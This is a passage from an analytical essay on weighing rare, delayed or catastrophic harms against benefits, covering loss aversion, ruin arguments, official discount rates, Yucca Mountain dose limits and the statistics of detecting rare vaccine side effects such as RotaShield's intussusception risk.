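Others reject the theory behind the theorem. Chew and Epstein (1987), in *The rationality of accepting compounds of unattractive gambles*, showed that more general theories of preference allow someone to refuse one bet and accept many. Stefánsson, in *Is risk aversion irrational?*, traces the disagreement to the single premise that if you would refuse another bet whatever the first 99 have brought, you should prefer 99 bets to 100. Someone who cares about the whole spread of possible results can deny this, because the 100th bet hardly widens the spread while the first 99 results are unknown, but is the only source of uncertainty once they are known. Stefánsson concludes that the argument gives such a person no independent reason to change their mind.

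The colleague's answers therefore seem defensible, but the reason given, that the law of averages makes a hundred bets safe, leaves out how bad the unlikely loss would be.

### How often people look for losses

The colleague's remark about feeling the loss more than the gain suggests another explanation. Benartzi and Thaler (1993), in *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, assumed that a person weighs each dollar lost 2.5 times as heavily as a dollar gained. A single toss is then worth ½ × 200 − ½ × 250 = −25, so the person refuses it. Two tosses judged together have a ¼ chance of winning $400, a ½ chance of winning $100 and a ¼ chance of losing $200. Together they are worth 100 + 50 − 125 = +25, so the person accepts. If the same person watches the tosses and judges each separately, the two tosses are worth −50.

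Benartzi and Thaler call this combination of loss aversion and frequent checking "myopic loss aversion". They distinguish the planning horizon, which for a young saver may be 30 years, from the evaluation period, which may be the three months between account statements. In their model, the evaluation period determines the choice. They used the model to explain why American stocks had earned 6.5 percentage points a year more than bonds since 1926, a gap too large for ordinary risk aversion to account for. From monthly returns up to 1990, they calculated that investors with typical loss aversion would find stocks and bonds equally attractive if they reviewed their savings about once a year.

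| Evaluation period | Extra yearly return needed to make stocks as attractive as bonds |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.5 points |
| 2 years | 4.65 points |
| 5 years | 3.0 points |
| 10 years | 2.0 points |
| 20 years | 1.4 points |

The match with the stock market is suggestive, but other theories might also produce it. Experiments provide more direct evidence. In *The Effect of Myopia and Loss Aversion on Risk Taking* (1997), the investors who received the most frequent feedback took the least risk and earned the least money. *Risk Aversion or Myopia?* (1999) reports that many people who turned down a series of bets accepted it once they saw the distribution of overall results, and that workers put more of their retirement savings into stocks when they saw long-term returns instead of one-year returns. Larson, List and Metcalfe found the same tendency among professional traders in *Can Myopic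 Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* (2016).

A health agency that reassessed a vaccine program after every injury might make the same mistake of judging the whole program by the latest period's results, because it would see the injuries at each review but not most of the illness prevented. Frequent review is still useful when it can reveal a rising hazard in time to stop treatment, as it can with natalizumab.

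Yet a longer view is reassuring only if people can recover from a loss and carry on. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) criticizes a textbook for advising readers to repeat any game with a favorable average. For example, a game might raise a player's entire wealth by 50% on heads and cut it by 40% on tails. Average wealth grows by 5% a round, but one win and one loss together leave the player with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the starting sum. After 100 rounds, the average is about 131 times the starting sum because a few players win enormous amounts, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 0.5% of it left. Each loss shrinks the stake on which later gains depend, and a terminal harm is the extreme case because it leaves nothing to build on.

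### A catastrophe with a fixed cost

Before turning to terminal harms, it helps to see what happens when a catastrophe is severe but has a fixed cost. A project yields a benefit of b a year until a catastrophe ends it. The catastrophe has a constant hazard of λ a year and causes a loss of L whenever it happens. The chance that the project is still running after t years is e^(−λt), and at a discount rate of r, a benefit or loss at that time has a weight of e^(−rt). While the project runs, its expected net benefit is b − λL a year. Up to a horizon of T years, the expected total is

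(b − λL) × [1 − e^(−(r + λ)T)] / (r + λ),

and with no limit on the horizon it becomes

(b − λL) / (r + λ).

Every factor except b − λL is positive, so neither the horizon nor the discount rate can change the verdict. The project is worth having if λ is less than b/L.

For example, a chemical plant yields 10 units of benefit a year, and an explosion would cost 2,000 units and close it. If the hazard is 0.4% a year, the expected loss is 8 units a year, and the plant is worth running over one year or a hundred. At a discount rate of 3%, its total value is about 59 units. If the hazard is 0.6%, the expected loss is 12 units a year, the total value is about −56 units, and the plant is not worth running over any horizon. A longer horizon makes an explosion more likely, but it increases the expected benefit in the same proportion.

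An explosion would end the plant's benefits. This loss limits how much good the project can do, but it is not a further harm or a reason against starting the project, because the comparison is with a world without the plant.

### When the harm destroys everything that follows

The result changes if the catastrophe also destroys what people would have had without the project. Its cost then depends on how much of the future the analysis includes. Let v be the value of an ordinary year under the comparator, and let the intervention add b a year but carry a hazard λ of a catastrophe that leaves nothing of value afterward. Some models of catastrophe from advanced AI have this structure. Over a window of T years, without discounting, the two options are worth

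with the intervention: (v + b) × (1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

without it: v × T.

When λT is small, (1 − e^(−λT))/λ is close to T − λT²/2. If we also ignore the small loss of the added benefit itself, the difference is

net benefit(T) ≈ bT − λvT²/2.

The first term is the yearly gain added up over the window. The second is the chance of a catastrophe, λT, multiplied by what it destroys, which is on average half the window, vT/2. The gain grows with the horizon and the loss with its square, so a long enough horizon always turns the verdict negative. The break-even time is

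T ≈ 2b / (λv).

An intervention that makes each year 1% better but carries a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe breaks even at about 2 × 0.01/0.001 = 20 years. The table uses the exact formula and gives all values as percentages of one ordinary year's value.

| Window | Gain if no catastrophe occurs | Expected loss from catastrophe | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 | 1 | +4 |
| 10 years | 10 | 5 | +5 |
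| 20 years | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 years | 50 | 124 | −74 |
| 100 years | 100 | 489 | −389 |

Discounting can now change the sign of the net benefit, which it could not do when the loss was fixed. With an unlimited horizon, the intervention is worth (v + b)/(r + λ) and the comparator v/r, so the intervention is better only if b/v exceeds λ/r. With these numbers, that requires a discount rate r above 10% a year.

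The end of the window also makes later exposure look less harmful. In a 20-year window, running the intervention during year 3 gains 1% of a year's value and puts about 17 years at risk, for an expected loss of 1.7%. Running it during year 17 puts only about 3 years at risk, for an expected loss of 0.3%. The expected loss exceeds the gain during the first ten years and falls below it during the last ten, so it seems best to wait until year 10 to start. This makes sense for a patient who expects to live 20 more years, because they will have fewer years to lose as they age. But it is an error for a population that will go on living after year 20, since people in year 21 would lose as much as anyone else. A short window is appropriate for a terminal harm only when little of value lies beyond it.

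### Whether repeated risk makes ruin certain

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue that no benefit can justify a repeated risk of ruin, by which they mean irreversible, total loss such as human extinction. If accepting a small risk of ruin looks reasonable once, the same reasoning supports accepting it again, and someone who keeps accepting it will eventually be ruined with probability 1. They conclude that policymakers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable, and should demand near-certainty about safety before acting.

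They apply this rule only to harms that can spread through a whole system. They think it covers genetically modified crops, because these can crossbreed with wild plants and enter most of the food supply. They exclude small-scale nuclear power because its accidents are local, and they also exclude vaccination.

If the risk per exposure is constant and repetition is unlimited, the probability of ruin does approach 100%, because the chance of avoiding it, (1 − p)ⁿ, shrinks toward zero. But this can take thousands of exposures. At the risk of 1 in 10,000 that Taleb and colleagues use as an illustration, the cumulative risk is 1% after 100 exposures, 50% after about 6,900 and 99% after about 46,000.

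Ruin also need not become certain if the hazard falls. The chance of never being ruined is e^(−Λ), where Λ is the hazard summed over all future years, and that sum can be finite. If the hazard starts at 0.1% a year and declines continuously at 5% a year, it adds up to 0.001/0.05, so the total risk never exceeds about 2%, however long the exposure lasts. Such a decline would move the break-even time in the 20-year example to a little over 30 years. If the hazard declined at 20% a year, the total risk would be only 0.5%, less than the 1% gain, and the intervention would be favorable at every horizon. This reply depends on evidence that the hazard is falling, and a run of years without a catastrophe is weak evidence of that when the yearly risk is small.

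Uncertainty about whether a danger exists has a similar effect. If there is a 1% chance that a new crop carries a ruin risk of 1% a year, and a 99% chance that it carries none, the risk in the first year is 1 in 10,000, as before. But the cumulative risk can never exceed 1%, because there is no risk to accumulate in the other 99% of cases. The fear about modified crops seems closer to this case than to repeated independent bets, since it concerns an unknown property of the crops more than a new chance of disaster each season. A 1% risk of ecological collapse is not certain ruin, though it would still be far too high for most purposes.

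Exposure can also stop. A government might allow only ten experiments that each carry a 1-in-10,000 risk, for a total of about 0.1%. Taleb and colleagues fairly object that whoever approved the tenth experiment will find the eleventh just as reasonable. Their argument resembles Samuelson's proof, except that each decision is to accept a risk rather than refuse it, and it is a good reason to assess the whole series in advance. When different people or countries make the decisions, each may count only its own exposure, which makes a limit on the total hard to enforce. But the argument supports a limit on cumulative risk, which need not be zero.

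Taleb and colleagues also have an argument that does not depend on repeated exposure. They count the harm of ruin as infinite because it lasts forever, so any chance of ruin outweighs every finite gain. A commenter on the statistician Gelman's blog (2015) asked why the benefits of modified crops could not also be infinite, or at least very large. A permanent improvement would count as infinite by the same reasoning. Infinite harms also make it impossible to rank options. If every available policy carries some chance of extinction, each has an infinite expected harm, and a policymaker who wants the least dangerous one has to go back to comparing probabilities. The finite model above avoids this problem and still gives terminal harms great weight, since its loss term grows with the square of the horizon.

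A related difficulty is what the risk of growing modified crops is compared with. *GMOs and the Precautionary Principle*, a reply by the agricultural economist Lusk (2014), endorses the writer Stuart Hayashi's complaint that the precautionary argument against the crops is like an experiment without a control group, because it assumes that growing them is riskier than not growing them. Lusk replaced "doing damage" with "creating benefits" in the argument and found that it supported adopting the crops just as well. The NESS (2014), a skeptics' society, accepted the argument's mathematics but called its conclusion too absolute and its biology naive.

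Taleb and colleagues reply that the natural comparator carries practically no risk of ruin, because life has survived trillions of natural variations over three billion years. They compare accepting genetically modified crops to avoid famine with playing Russian roulette to escape poverty, and add that hunger comes mainly from bad economic and agricultural policy. The long record is decent evidence about natural hazards, though weaker than it looks, since nobody would be here to record a failure. It is little evidence about human-made dangers. Taleb and colleagues themselves argue that global trade and travel have made catastrophes more likely to spread, so forgoing a new technology today does not restore the conditions under which that record accumulated.

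If the comparator has its own risk of ruin, the break-even formula should use the difference between the two hazards. An intervention that adds a hazard of 0.1% a year but removes an existing hazard of 0.05% a year has a net hazard of 0.05%, and its break-even time doubles from 20 to about 40 years. If it removes 0.15% a year, it lowers the total risk, so a longer horizon strengthens the case for it, and a rule against ruin should forbid refusing it.

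## Effects decades or centuries away: discounting and cut-off dates

A fixed horizon counts an effect in its last year in full and ignores the same effect one year later. Discounting replaces this sudden cut-off with a gradual one, in which each year has slightly less weight than the year before. At a discount rate of r, an effect t years away has a weight of

1 / (1 + r)^t.

At a discount rate of 3% a year, an effect 23 years away counts for about half as much as the same effect today, and a harm a century away counts for about 5% as much. The weights of all future years add up to 1/r, where r is the discount rate, so a constant yearly benefit that continued forever would be worth about 33 times one year's undiscounted benefit. The first century accounts for 95% of that total.

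Discounting can make the verdict on an intervention favorable when its harms come late. Suppose a pesticide yields 1 unit of benefit a year for 20 years, and its residues in groundwater cause 100 units of harm in year 100. Without discounting, the pesticide does a net harm of 80 units. At an annual discount rate of 3%, the benefits are worth 14.9 units today and the harm only 5.2, so the verdict is favorable. The verdict switches at a rate of about 1.8%.

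Discounting can also turn the verdict against an intervention whose benefits come late. Suppose a childhood vaccine causes 20 severe reactions per million children in the first weeks, then prevents one equally severe cancer per million in each year from 41 to 80. Without discounting, it prevents 40 cancers per million and causes 20 reactions. At an annual discount rate of 3%, the 40 cancers count for only 7.1, so the vaccine does net harm equivalent to about 13 severe reactions per million. Its benefits outweigh its harms only at discount rates below about 1.2%.

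### Why a later effect might count for less

The UK government's rate comes from a formula named after the economist Frank Ramsey. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), a supplement to the Green Book, the government's guide to appraising policies, gives it as

r = δ + μg + L.

Here δ is pure time preference, the lower weight an effect gets only because it comes later. The term μg reflects growing wealth, and L allows for catastrophes and other risks that appraisals leave out. In February 2026 the Treasury used 0.5% for δ, 2% for μg and 1% for L, which add up to 3.5%.

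The least controversial argument for discounting is that if people in the future are richer, an extra pound will matter less to them. The Treasury assumed that consumption per person grows by 2% a year (g) and that someone with twice as much to spend gains half as much from an extra pound (μ = 1). The value of an extra pound then halves every 35 years, as consumption doubles. But a stroke is no less bad for a rich person than for a poor one, so the Treasury dropped the wealth term for effects on health and life and discounted them at 1.5%. With the lower rates it applied after year 30, a financial loss a century away kept about 5% of its weight and a loss of health about 28%.

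Uncertainty can raise or lower the discount rate. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) add a percentage point for ordinary projects, because these tend to pay off most when the economy is doing well and people need the gains least. They subtract half a point for the chance of a severe economic disaster, since anything saved for the future is worth more if people turn out to be poor. For programs that protect society in its worst moments, such as pandemic preparedness, they recommend a starting rate of 1.5% instead of 3%. On their full schedules, a benefit a century away has a weight of about 34% if it comes from such a program and 8% if it comes from an ordinary project, a difference large enough to decide many cases that involve preventing rare severe harms.

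The last reason is that the effect may never happen, because the patient dies or society collapses first. A constant hazard therefore reduces the expected value of later effects just as a discount rate would. But individual mortality explains little of people's impatience, since Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) note in *Why wait?* that it predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times lower than those observed in people and animals. The Treasury's 1% for L is too high to reflect only the risk of collapse, since it would give society only a 37% chance of lasting another century. According to Freeman and Groom, the figure combined existential risk, individual mortality and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, in unspecified proportions.

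That mixture can lead to double counting. Most medical models already remove patients when they die. If patients die at a rate of 2% a year, 55% are alive after 30 years, and the model correctly counts 55% of the benefit in that year. An analyst who also adds two percentage points to the discount rate for mortality would count only 30%. Freeman and Groom recommend keeping individual mortality out of the discount rate and allowing for obsolescence in the estimates of benefit.

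The hazard of a terminal catastrophe that the intervention itself might cause belongs only on the intervention's side of the comparison. An analyst who also includes it in the discount rate counts it twice, which lowers the value of the future under both options and makes destroying that future look less harmful.

### The dispute over pure time preference

Ramsey thought pure time preference indefensible, and many philosophers and economists agree. A person's pain is no less bad because it happens in 2126. Even at a rate of only 0.5% a year, one death today outweighs 146 deaths a thousand years from now. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change, concluded that governments should not apply pure time preference to large, irreversible transfers of wealth from future people to present ones. The Treasury partly accepted this by requiring a second calculation without pure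 time preference (δ) for any proposal with a horizon beyond 50 years.

Defenders of pure time preference note that people prefer to have good things sooner, and argue that a government should respect the preferences of the people it serves. In York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* (2026), a discussion among health economists, Matthew Taylor traces discounting to this impatience. Others argue that people owe more to their own generation and their children than to distant strangers. A third argument is that without pure time preference, people today would have to make enormous sacrifices, because there may be so many future people to benefit.

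The first of these arguments seems too weak to justify discounting other people's lives. Patients may discount their own later years, as some of the lung cancer patients did, but that doesn't entitle them to discount somebody else's. Nor do patients always prefer better health now. Hayden Holmes, in the same discussion, suggests that many people would accept slightly worse health today in exchange for better health in old age. The argument from sacrifice is stronger, but growing wealth and the risk of collapse already limit how much the present must give up. Special obligations to one's own generation may justify giving its interests some extra weight, though it is hard to see why those obligations would weaken by the same percentage every year for a thousand years.

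Freeman and Groom keep δ at 0.5%, but concede that there is little good evidence on what the public prefers. They would replace the second calculation with published figures for the undiscounted benefits and costs in each period, so that ministers can consider fairness between generations separately. This lets readers see when the harms occur, which they cannot tell from a single discounted total.

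### Why the rate might fall over time

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 1998 that if the right discount rate is uncertain, the distant future should be discounted at close to the lowest plausible rate. This is because the analyst should average the weights that the possible rates give to a future effect, not the rates themselves. If the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the weight at 5% shrinks much faster, so for effects a century or more away the average comes almost entirely from the weight at 1%.

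| Years from now | Weight at 1% | Weight at 5% | Average weight | Single rate with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.5% | 61.4% | 76.0% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 37.0% | 0.8% | 18.9% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 13.7% | 0.006% | 6.8% | 1.4% |
| 500 | 0.7% | almost 0 | 0.3% | 1.1% |

If the discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, a harm in year 100 should get the average of the weights under the two rates, which is about 19%. Nearly all of that weight comes from the 1% case. An analyst who used the average rate of 3% would give the harm a weight of about 5%, less than a third of the correct figure.

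The economist Christian Gollier objected that the same uncertainty can lead to the opposite conclusion. If the analyst averages the future value of a pound invested today, the high rates dominate the average and the single rate rises with time. Gollier and Weitzman settled the disagreement in 2010 by showing that both approaches give a falling rate once the analysis allows for how much an extra pound matters in each scenario.

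The evidence supports only a modest decline in the discount rate over time. Freeman and Groom tested this on British consumption data from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary fluctuations in growth were too small and short-lived to lower the rate much. Only the possibility of a lasting shift to slower growth had a larger effect, lowering the rate by about 0.75 percentage points over a century. In the February 2026 schedule, the rate fell by one percentage point, from 3.5% to 3% after year 30 and 2.5% after year 75.

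### HPV vaccination at five sets of discount rates

Human papillomavirus (HPV) causes most cervical cancers, usually decades after infection. A vaccine for schoolgirls therefore costs money at once but prevents most cancers much later. Jit, Choi and Edmunds (2008), in *Economic evaluation of human papillomavirus vaccination in the United Kingdom*, modeled a program that vaccinated 12-year-old girls, with 80% receiving all three doses, and followed it for 100 years. Trials had shown protection for only about five years, so they tried several assumptions about how long it would last. The table gives the median cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) gained.

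| Discount rate for costs / for health | Protection lasts 10 years on average | 20 years | For life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | £48,911 | £33,115 | £22,785 |
| 3.5% / 3.5% | £33,868 | £22,474 | £15,094 |
| 0% / 0% | £11,273 | £7,017 | £4,320 |
| 6% / 1.5% | £5,225 | £3,495 | £2,385 |
| 3.5% / 0% | £3,446 | £2,238 | £1,470 |

At the time, the UK's health service generally paid for treatments that cost less than £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. With 20 years of protection, the vaccine's cost per QALY was within that range at a discount rate of 3.5%, above it at 5% and well below it at zero. Moving from 3.5% to zero cut the cost per QALY by a factor of 3.2, a larger reduction than came from extending protection from ten years to a lifetime. That factor is equivalent to a typical QALY arriving about 34 years after the spending. Offering the vaccine at 13 or 14 looked better value than at 12,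 partly because the benefits came sooner after vaccination.

The undiscounted figures probably still make the vaccine look less cost-effective than it is. The model stopped after 100 years, so it counted the cost of vaccinating girls in its last decades but missed most of the cancers they would have avoided. Discounting at 3.5% gives those decades very little weight, but without discounting they count as much as any others, so the choice of cut-off becomes important again.

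The last two rows use a lower discount rate for health than for money, which makes the vaccine look extremely cheap. In 1983, Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin showed that if future costs are discounted but future health is not, any program looks better if it starts a year later. The same will be true next year, so the program never starts. The problem is milder with rates of 1.5% for health and 3.5% for costs. A year's delay then loses 1.5% of the health benefit and saves 3.5% of the cost, so it is better to start now if the benefit is worth more than about 2.3 times the cost.

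Freeman and Groom want the Treasury to abandon the separate, lower discount rate for health. Officials would instead convert each year's health effects into money and discount them like everything else. If the value of health rises by 2% a year as people grow richer, the result is almost the same as with the lower rate, but the assumption about rising value is explicit and can be tested.

### Official rates in 2026

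In late 2026 the UK government cut its headline discount rate from 3.5% to 3%, the first reduction in more than 20 years. It accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and will review the rate every five years, according to the University of York (2026). The rate applies to regulation as well as public spending. The 1.5% rate for health comes from the February guidance and may have changed when the Treasury revised that guidance in October.

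NICE, the body that decides which medicines the health service in England should fund, sets its own discount rate and has generally used 3.5% for both costs and health. NICE (2026) raised the acceptable cost to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY, but DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* reports that NICE's latest reforms left the discount rate unchanged. NICE therefore gives health benefits 30 years away a weight of 36%, compared with 64% at the Treasury's February rate for health.

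In the United States, the White House budget office sets the discount rates for federal regulation in Circular A-4. Under the 2003 version, agencies were to calculate results at both 3%, an estimate of the return on ordinary savings, and 7%, an estimate of the return on private investment. A 2023 revision replaced these with 2%, but President Trump ordered the 2003 version reinstated in January 2025. The two rates can support opposite verdicts, because a harm 30 years away counts for 41% of its full value at a 3% rate and 13% at 7%. For medical treatments, American health economists commonly use 3%.

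Many official schedules also have an end date. Since 2018 HM Treasury has limited these calculations to 125 years. The limit makes little difference to a steady stream of benefits, because under the February schedule the later years would add only about 4% to the total. But it entirely excludes any harm that begins after year 125. Freeman and Groom recommend that officials stop using standard rates at that point and directly analyze the effects on future people's welfare, for example when assessing the dismantling of nuclear sites.

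### Yucca Mountain and the peak-risk rule

Nuclear waste stays dangerous for so long that even a very low discount rate makes the most distant deaths count for almost nothing. At 0.1% a year, a death 10,000 years from now would count for about 1/22,000 of a death today. American regulators instead set a limit on the radiation dose that a future person living near a waste site may receive, so the dispute became about how long the limit should apply.

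In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as the only site to study for a permanent repository for the country's spent nuclear fuel. In 1992 it told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write safety standards for the site consistent with advice from the National Academy of Sciences. In 1995 the Academy's committee found no scientific basis for limiting the assessment to 10,000 years, the period the EPA used for other nuclear waste. The committee judged that the rock would be stable enough for useful predictions for about a million years, and that the highest risk might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years after the site closed. It therefore recommended assessing the risk at its peak, whenever that occurred within the period of geological stability.

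The EPA nevertheless chose a 10,000-year cut-off in its 2001 standard, with a limit of 15 millirem a year, about a twentieth of the average American's exposure to natural radiation. It argued that predictions beyond that point were too uncertain to use in licensing decisions. But the Energy Department's engineers expected most of the waste containers to last longer than 10,000 years. The assessment period would therefore have ended before most of the harm could begin, much as the first two years of the dengue vaccine trials ended before the excess hospital admissions appeared.

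Nevada and several environmental groups sued. In July 2004 a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the 10,000-year period because the 1992 law required it to be consistent with the Academy's advice, and it was not. The court did not rule that 10,000 years was too short in principle, and Congress could have restored the period by changing the law. In 2008 the EPA kept the 15-millirem limit for the first 10,000 years and added a 100-millirem limit for the period from then until one million years. It had first proposed 350 millirem for the later period.

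A person born just after year 10,000 may thus receive almost seven times the dose allowed for their parents. Regulators usually assume that cancer risk is proportional to dose, so the new standard also tolerates almost seven times the risk. The EPA justified the higher limit on the grounds that predictions that far ahead are uncertain. This is a weak reason for less protection, since the true dose could be higher than predicted as well as lower. Still, the change is tiny by the standards of discounting, since a discount rate of only 0.02% a year would produce the same difference over 10,000 years.

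A peak-risk rule suits harms that fall on people who gain nothing from the intervention and cannot consent to it, because it protects the most exposed generation, however far in the future it lives. But it measures total harm poorly, because it gives the same score to a peak that lasts a decade and one that lasts 100,000 years, and to a leak that reaches ten people and one that reaches a city.

The rule also doesn't compare the repository with the alternative. The waste already exists, and if it isn't buried, it stays in pools and steel casks near the surface, which are safe only as long as somebody maintains them. A repository could exceed the limit in the distant future and still cause less harm than surface storage. The Obama administration moved to abandon Yucca Mountain in 2010, and the repository has never opened. The spent fuel remains at dozens of sites across the country, where no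 million-year limit applies.

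## How long it takes to observe a rare harm

The harms of most drugs, vaccines and machines emerge eventually, unlike the outcomes predicted for Yucca Mountain, which nobody alive could have checked. But their common benefits show up much sooner. Suppose a vaccine prevents 90% of cases of a disease that one child in ten catches each winter. In a trial with 1,000 children in each group, about 100 unvaccinated children and 10 vaccinated ones fall ill, so the benefit is clear after one winter. If the vaccine also severely injures 1 child in 10,000, the trial has only about a 10% chance of including such an injury.

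Roughly nine such trials in ten would record no injuries, and most of the others would record one, giving an estimated risk of 1 in 1,000. The estimates are correct on average, but a single early trial usually makes the vaccine look harmless and occasionally makes it look ten times as dangerous as it is.

### The rule of three

A trial without injuries still limits how large the risk can be. If each person has a risk p, the chance that all n people escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small risks ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

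p ≈ 3/n.

If none of n people suffers a particular harm, the rule of three puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its risk at about 3/n. If the true risk were higher, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no cases among n people. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for any series of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a death can be 95% confident only that the risk is at most 1%. By the same rule, researchers need about 30,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 in 10,000. The n can also count uses, such as miles driven by a car or test conversations with an AI model before its release.

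The bound is a poor substitute for an estimate, though. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper bounds may backfire when analysts use them in decision calculations. Suppose an analyst starts by treating every possible risk as equally likely. After n uses without harm, the average of the possible risks, weighted by their updated probabilities, is about 1/n, a third of the 3/n bound. With 300 clean operations, the bound of 1% makes a new procedure look worse than an old one that kills 0.5% of patients, while the average of 0.33% makes it look better. Adding bounds for separate harms is also too pessimistic, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. For two unobserved harms, the sum is 6/n, but the 95% bound for their total risk is about 4.7/n.

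A single case also proves little if the illness occurs without the product. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* (July 1999) reports that before rotavirus vaccination, New York hospitals admitted 51 babies with intussusception per 100,000 infant-years. At that rate, about 15 of 30,000 unvaccinated babies would develop it within a year, and that number would often vary by four in either direction by chance. Three extra cases caused by a vaccine would therefore be hard to notice over a year, but they would stand out if they all occurred in the week after a dose, when researchers would expect only 0.3 cases.

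### RotaShield

RotaShield, the first American rotavirus vaccine, reached the market before anyone had tested it in enough babies to show whether it caused intussusception. Across 27 trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated babies developed the condition, compared with 1 of 4,633 in the control groups, according to the National Academies' *Case Study of a Mitigation-Selection Decision*. Chance could easily explain the difference. If the vaccine causes one extra case per 10,000 babies, as later studies suggest, trials of that size would include one extra case on average and would have a 37% chance of including none. The same program of trials was large enough to show that the vaccine prevented 80–100% of severe rotavirus illness.

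The FDA licensed RotaShield on August 31, 1998, with intussusception on the label as a possible reaction. By July 7, 1999, VAERS, the national reporting system, had received reports of 15 cases, 12 of them in babies who fell ill within a week of a dose. That number was not high in itself, because CDC calculated that 14 to 16 babies would develop intussusception by chance in the week after a dose, based on the manufacturer's estimate that doctors had given 1.5 million doses.

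The reports were alarming because doctors report only a fraction of the cases they see, and because these cases clustered in the days after vaccination, mostly after the first dose. In the previous eight years VAERS had received only four reports of intussusception after other vaccines, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (2004). Early data from Kaiser Permanente in Northern California also suggested a higher risk, with a relative risk of 1.9 for all time after vaccination, 3.7 for the first three weeks and 5.7 for the first week. None of these ratios was statistically significant, and the first-week ratio depended on a single baby.

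CDC recommended suspending the vaccine on July 16, ten and a half months after it was licensed, and the manufacturer withdrew it in October. By the end of 1999, VAERS had received 112 reports. Two larger studies then found that the risk of intussusception three to seven days after the first dose was 37 and 30 times the normal level.

Even a 30-fold increase over five days adds few cases, and estimates of the absolute risk fell as evidence accumulated. The table draws on the National Academies' account and on *Intussusception, Rotavirus, and Oral Vaccines* (Peter and Myers, 2002), which summarizes a 2001 workshop.

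| Evidence | Babies vaccinated per extra case |
|---|---|
| CDC's original estimate | 2,500 to 5,000 |
| Case-control study in 19 states | 4,670 to 9,474 |
| Records of 10 managed care organizations | 11,073 |
| Workshop summary, 2002 | about 10,000 (range 5,000 to 12,000) |
| Reassessments in 2003 | 10,000 to 32,000 |

Some researchers suspected that the vaccine only brought forward cases that would have happened anyway. If so, it would add cases over a one-week horizon but not over a year. Vaccinated babies would then have had a lower risk than unvaccinated babies after the initial rise, but CDC reports that the two groups had equal risks after day 21. Peter and Myers caution that an early version of this result was based on small numbers.

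The makers of the next two vaccines ran far larger trials. *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* (2006) reports on 68,038 babies, half of whom received RotaTeq, and *Safety and efficacy of an attenuated vaccine against severe rotavirus gastroenteritis* (2006) on 63,225, half of whom received Rotarix. Each vaccine group had more than 30,000 babies, about what the rule of three requires for a risk of 1 in 10,000. In the RotaTeq trial, 6 vaccinated babies and 5 in the placebo group developed intussusception within 42 days of a dose. Over a year, the totals were 12 and 15.

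These trials showed that a risk as large as RotaShield's was unlikely, but they could not rule out a smaller one. *Intussusception Risk After Rotavirus Vaccination in U.S. Infants* (Yih, Lieu and colleagues, 2013) later examined 507,874 first doses of RotaTeq and estimated about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000. At that rate, the RotaTeq trial would have included half an extra case on average. *Monovalent rotavirus vaccine elevates intussusception risk*, in Contemporary Pediatrics, reports an estimate of 5.3 per 100,000 for Rotarix, based on six cases.

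*Safety of vaccines used for routine immunization in the United States* (Gidengil, Goetz and colleagues, 2021) pooled 19 studies of the newer vaccines and found no increase in intussusception at the latest follow-up. This is weak evidence against a small early harm. An extra 1.5 cases per 100,000 would raise a baby's risk over a year by only about 3%, and the pooled result can't rule out an increase that small, because the relative risk of 0.65 has a confidence interval that reaches 1.05.

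### Choosing the risk window

Many vaccine safety studies compare each person with themselves. *Use of the self-controlled case-series method in vaccine safety studies* (Weldeselassie, Whitaker and Farrington, 2011) explains and reviews one such method, the self-controlled case series, which includes only people who had the illness under study. Researchers divide each person's observation time into a risk window after vaccination and a control period, usually all the remaining time. If the vaccine has no effect, cases should occur at the same rate in both, apart from the effects of age and season. Sex, family background and chronic illness cannot distort the comparison, because they are the same in both periods.

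Yih and colleagues used a simpler version, with risk windows of 1–7 and 1–21 days after a dose and a control period of days 22–42. After the first dose of RotaTeq, they found 5 cases in the first week and 3 in the three control weeks, so the daily rate was five times as high in the first week. They then adjusted for the normal rise in intussusception with age, which raised the estimated relative risk to 9.1. The confidence interval is wide, from 2.2 to 39, because there were so few cases.

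Researchers should fix the risk window before they see the results. They can base it on earlier studies, expert opinion or biology. One study of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine looked for seizures caused by the measles component on days 6–11 and by the mumps component on days 15–35. *Assessing the risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome in older adults* used the first 42 days after vaccination against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) as the risk window and compared them with all later time. It left out time before vaccination because people who have just had the syndrome may postpone or refuse the vaccine.

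An invented example shows the effect of choosing the wrong window. In a study that follows people for 12 weeks after vaccination, one case of an illness normally occurs each week. The vaccine causes three extra cases in the first week, one in the second and none later. The last column gives the probability of seeing at least the observed number of cases if the vaccine had no effect, assuming the expected number is known exactly.

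| Risk window | Cases in window | Cases expected from control weeks | Relative risk | Extra cases counted | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 4 | 1.1 | 3.7 | 2.9 | 2.5% |
| 2 weeks | 6 | 2 | 3.0 | 4 | 1.7% |
| 6 weeks | 10 | 6 | 1.7 | 4 | 8.4% |

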